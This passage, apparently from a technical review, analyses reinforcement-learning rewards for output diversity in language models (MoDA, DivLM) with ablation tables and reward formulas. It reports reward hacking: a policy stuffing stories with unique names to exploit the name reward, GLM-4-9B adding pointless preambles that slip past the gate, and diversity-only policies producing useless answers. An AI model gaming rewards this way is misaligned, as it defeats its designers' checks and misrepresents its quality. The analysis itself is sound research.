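| PreScience | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.136 → 0.194 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Without hidden reasoning, the gains look good on NoveltyBench but come with a small loss of quality on HypoBench. PreScience measures quality by similarity to the paper that scientists wrote, so more varied proposals will naturally score somewhat lower.

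The results with hidden reasoning are more worrying. The mean distance between answers to the *same* prompt was 0.909, slightly more than all-mpnet-base-v2 gave for random sentences from scientific abstracts in the comparison by Gao, Xu and colleagues. Quality on NoveltyBench also fell by almost a third.

The paper nevertheless presents MoDA as best on both variety and quality for Infinite-Chat. The quality figure is the model's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, answered without roles, so it doesn't measure whether the varied answers were good. That accuracy did rise in the setting without hidden reasoning, from 62.9% to 73.2%, mostly because of large gains on two multiple-choice tests.

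The ablations give better evidence for the gate, because they also measure accuracy with the roles switched on.

| Version | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance on Infinite-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted with roles | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
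| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| MoDA with one role | 69.0 | 69.9 | 0.239 |
| MoDA | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

When the researchers added the two terms, a diversity weight of 10 reduced accuracy with roles to 5.7%. The gated reward kept it at 71.6% even with a weight of 100. The gate prevents the worst failures and makes the results less sensitive to the choice of weight. The roles contribute little to the distance, since training with one role produced nearly the same distance. No version removes any one penalty or replaces the adaptive threshold with a fixed one, so how much those parts help is unknown.

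The researchers trained a classifier to recognize conceptually different answers. It gave its highest score to the policy trained on diversity alone, whose answers were mostly useless, so it doesn't distinguish useful differences from irrelevant ones either.

MoDA's distance in the ablations is about half the headline figure because these runs lasted two epochs instead of four. An earlier abstract of *Forty Shades of Blue* reported a 29.1% gain in embedding diversity, whereas the September version reports 155.5%, averaged over the four tests. Training time may explain part of this gap. Distance was evidently still rising after two epochs, and doubling the training time again might bring answers without hidden reasoning closer to the levels seen with it.

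Published samples show changes in both content and style. Asked for a rum cocktail, the original model gave three piña coladas and three margaritas, although margaritas normally contain tequila. The six roles produced six drinks with different names, one in the voice of a sailor's barman and another as a decree from the "Grand Library of Oasis Prime", but three of the six were variations on dark rum, pineapple juice and lime juice. Given a chess opening to reply to, roles 3 and 6 produced almost identical text, and role 4 gave a move for the wrong side.

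### Length penalties in two directions

MoDA's length penalty starts at 512 tokens, so it can't stop a policy from becoming terse, as the DGRPO policy did in the experiment by Albalak and colleagues. The average answer in that experiment was only about half of 512 tokens even before training.

The gate might do better, because a one-line answer could fail a threshold based on the original model's full paragraphs. MoDA's reward model belongs to the same family as the one used for DGRPO, and the researchers say it favours long answers. But nobody has tested this, and the same preference also encourages padding. With GLM-4-9B, the policy learned to open its answers with pointless preambles, which passed the gate and were too short to incur the length penalty. NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.14 to about 2.7, and removing the preambles restored it only to 3.3.

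A reward model that gives short answers higher scores would not protect against terseness. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found that ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, scored shorter stories higher when judging five-sentence stories. Their diversity measure, based on how unpredictable the text is, did the same. When they reproduced DivPO, a method that trains on pairs in which the preferred response is the more diverse one, the preferred responses were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones.

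Deshpande and colleagues controlled for length by keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words, which cut the average gap to about one word. Training on these pairs still increased diversity. Online methods such as GRPO have no fixed pairs to filter, but penalizing outputs for being longer or shorter than the original would serve the same purpose.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, from October 2026, penalizes only short outputs, because reinforcement learning had made its stories shorter. A story of $L$ words loses

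$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{L}{\bar L}\right)$$

where $\bar L$ is the original model's average of 481 words. With this penalty the trained model averaged 484 words, compared with 366 and 410 under two exponential penalties. It does nothing about padding, but a limit of 700 tokens per story leaves little room for that.

### Rewarding genre, tone, style and names

The same study replaces the single distance with four kinds of variety. For each prompt, its model DivLM writes ten stories. A language-model judge gives each story one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy). The judge also lists the people and places named in each story.

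For genre, tone and style, the reward is highest when the labels are spread evenly, which for ten stories and three tones means a split of 4, 3 and 3. If eight stories are neutral, one is humorous and one is somber, each neutral story gets 0.33 and the other two get 0.67 each. If all ten are neutral, they all get 0. A story with a rare label therefore gets more than one with a very common label, but unlike with a distance-based reward, making the story even more unusual doesn't increase its reward further.

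The diversity reward is the average of these three scores and a score for names. A story receives it only if it passes at least two of three quality checks: following the prompt, containing no remarks to the user, and reaching an ending. Malformed stories get a fixed penalty.

Before this training, the researchers continued the base model's pretraining on about 18 million tokens of fiction. This weakened its ability to follow instructions, so they added back 60% of the difference in weights between the ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base.

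### The cosine version

To test the new reward, the researchers trained another copy of the model from the same starting point, using pairwise cosine distance as the reward instead. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first five rows are diversity rewards, and distance is halved, as elsewhere in that study.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | After fiction pretraining | Cosine version | DivLM |
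|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 0.293 | 0.413 | 0.546 | 0.606 |
| Tone | 0.345 | 0.532 | 0.360 | 0.667 |
| Style | 0.291 | 0.546 | 0.237 | 0.644 |
| Names | 0.581 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.902 |
| Average of the four | 0.378 | 0.570 | 0.486 | 0.705 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.125 | 0.174 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Quality | 0.922 | 0.742 | 0.959 | 0.990 |

The cosine version reached the highest semantic distance and raised the average diversity reward by 28.6% over the instruction-tuned model. But all of that gain came from the fiction pretraining, and reinforcement learning with cosine distance then reversed part of it. Genre diversity rose, name diversity barely changed, and diversity of tone and style fell sharply, with style ending below the instruction-tuned model. This is expected from an embedder trained mainly to recognize subjects, since a change of genre usually brings new subject matter,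 whereas the same events can be told through dialogue or description.

The distance reward may not be the only cause of the narrower tone and style. Only 11% of stories were complete after the fiction pretraining, so reinforcement learning also had to restore quality, and this alone could have had the same effect. The study doesn't include a run with only the quality reward, which would have settled the question. Results for a second model, Gemma-2-9B, hint at another cause, because its tone reward fell slightly during reinforcement learning, from 0.567 to 0.542, even though the full DivLM reward includes tone.

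The starting model also mattered a great deal. When the researchers applied the named rewards directly to the instruction-tuned Llama, without the fiction pretraining, the average diversity reward reached only 0.447, which is lower than the cosine version reached with the pretraining.

Average diversity reward favours DivLM, which was trained on it. The cosine version was trained on distance and likewise scored higher on that measure. DivLM's distance score is more independent evidence, since it came within 2% of the cosine version's without training on distance. The study's human readers didn't rate the cosine version, so there is no human evidence on the ablation.

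The labels behind the measure are fairly reliable on ordinary text. On 100 stories, the judge matched the human labels 82.7% of the time for genre, 81.7% for tone and 91.7% for style, while human annotators matched one another 80.6%, 84.6% and 89.3% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, which can be high with only three tones or styles. The same judge also seems to have supplied labels for both training and evaluation. In the audit of mathematics solutions, a policy trained on one judge's labels lost its apparent variety when a second judge did the counting. The story study does not include a check with a second judge.

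### Exploiting the name reward

The reward for names led to an exploit of its own. For each name in a story, leaving out any from the prompt, the formula takes the share of the other stories in the group that also contain it. If $\bar f_i$ is the average of these shares over all the names in story $i$, the original reward was

$$R_i = (1 - \bar f_i)^5$$

Suppose a story has two names, one that appears in all ten stories in its group and one that appears in no other story. The story scores $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. Adding eight more unique names raises the score to $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, even though the overused name is still there. The policy learned to exploit this loophole, and the number of different names per group of ten stories rose from 28 to 62.

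The researchers tried three repairs:

| Formula | Different names per group | Repeated names per group |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, no training | 28 | 4.7 |
| Original formula | 62 | 2.8 |
| Penalty for an unusual number of names | 49 | 2.4 |
| Exponential of the summed repeats | 21 | 2.1 |
| Cap based on the original model's usual number | 26 | 1.5 |

The explicit penalty was too weak. The exponential formula adds the shares instead of averaging them, so extra names no longer dilute a repeated one. However, it also makes leaving names out an easy way to avoid repeats. The final reward uses the cap, which limits how much extra names can dilute a repeated one.

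A model can earn even the capped reward by renaming the characters and changing nothing else. Embedding distance has the same weakness, but in the capped reward it is at least visible in the formula and limited to a quarter of the diversity reward.

### What each repair costs

MoDA's safeguards require little task-specific information, so the same reward can train a model to suggest cocktails or scientific hypotheses. The drawback is a growing set of rules and weights, each added to counter an exploit that someone has already noticed. GLM-4-9B needed a language penalty at least a hundred times larger than the other models did, and still none of the rules caught its preambles.

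Naming the dimensions doesn't remove the need for such rules. DivLM also has a length penalty, a cap on names, a minimum of 50 words, and checks for repetitive vocabulary, leaked markers and missing final punctuation. The definition of an even spread needed some tuning too. The simplest formula scored 1.63 out of 3 on the combined score for genre, tone and style, and the chosen one scored 1.92.

The larger drawback is that the researchers have to decide beforehand which differences count. An even spread over nine genres may suit an open prompt, but it is an odd goal for one that calls for a ghost story. Other tasks would need new categories and a new test of the judge. The study introduces the problem with stories that differ in surface details but have the same plot, yet plot is not among its four dimensions. DivLM can therefore earn the full diversity reward for ten stories that differ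 in genre, tone, style and names but have essentially the same plot.
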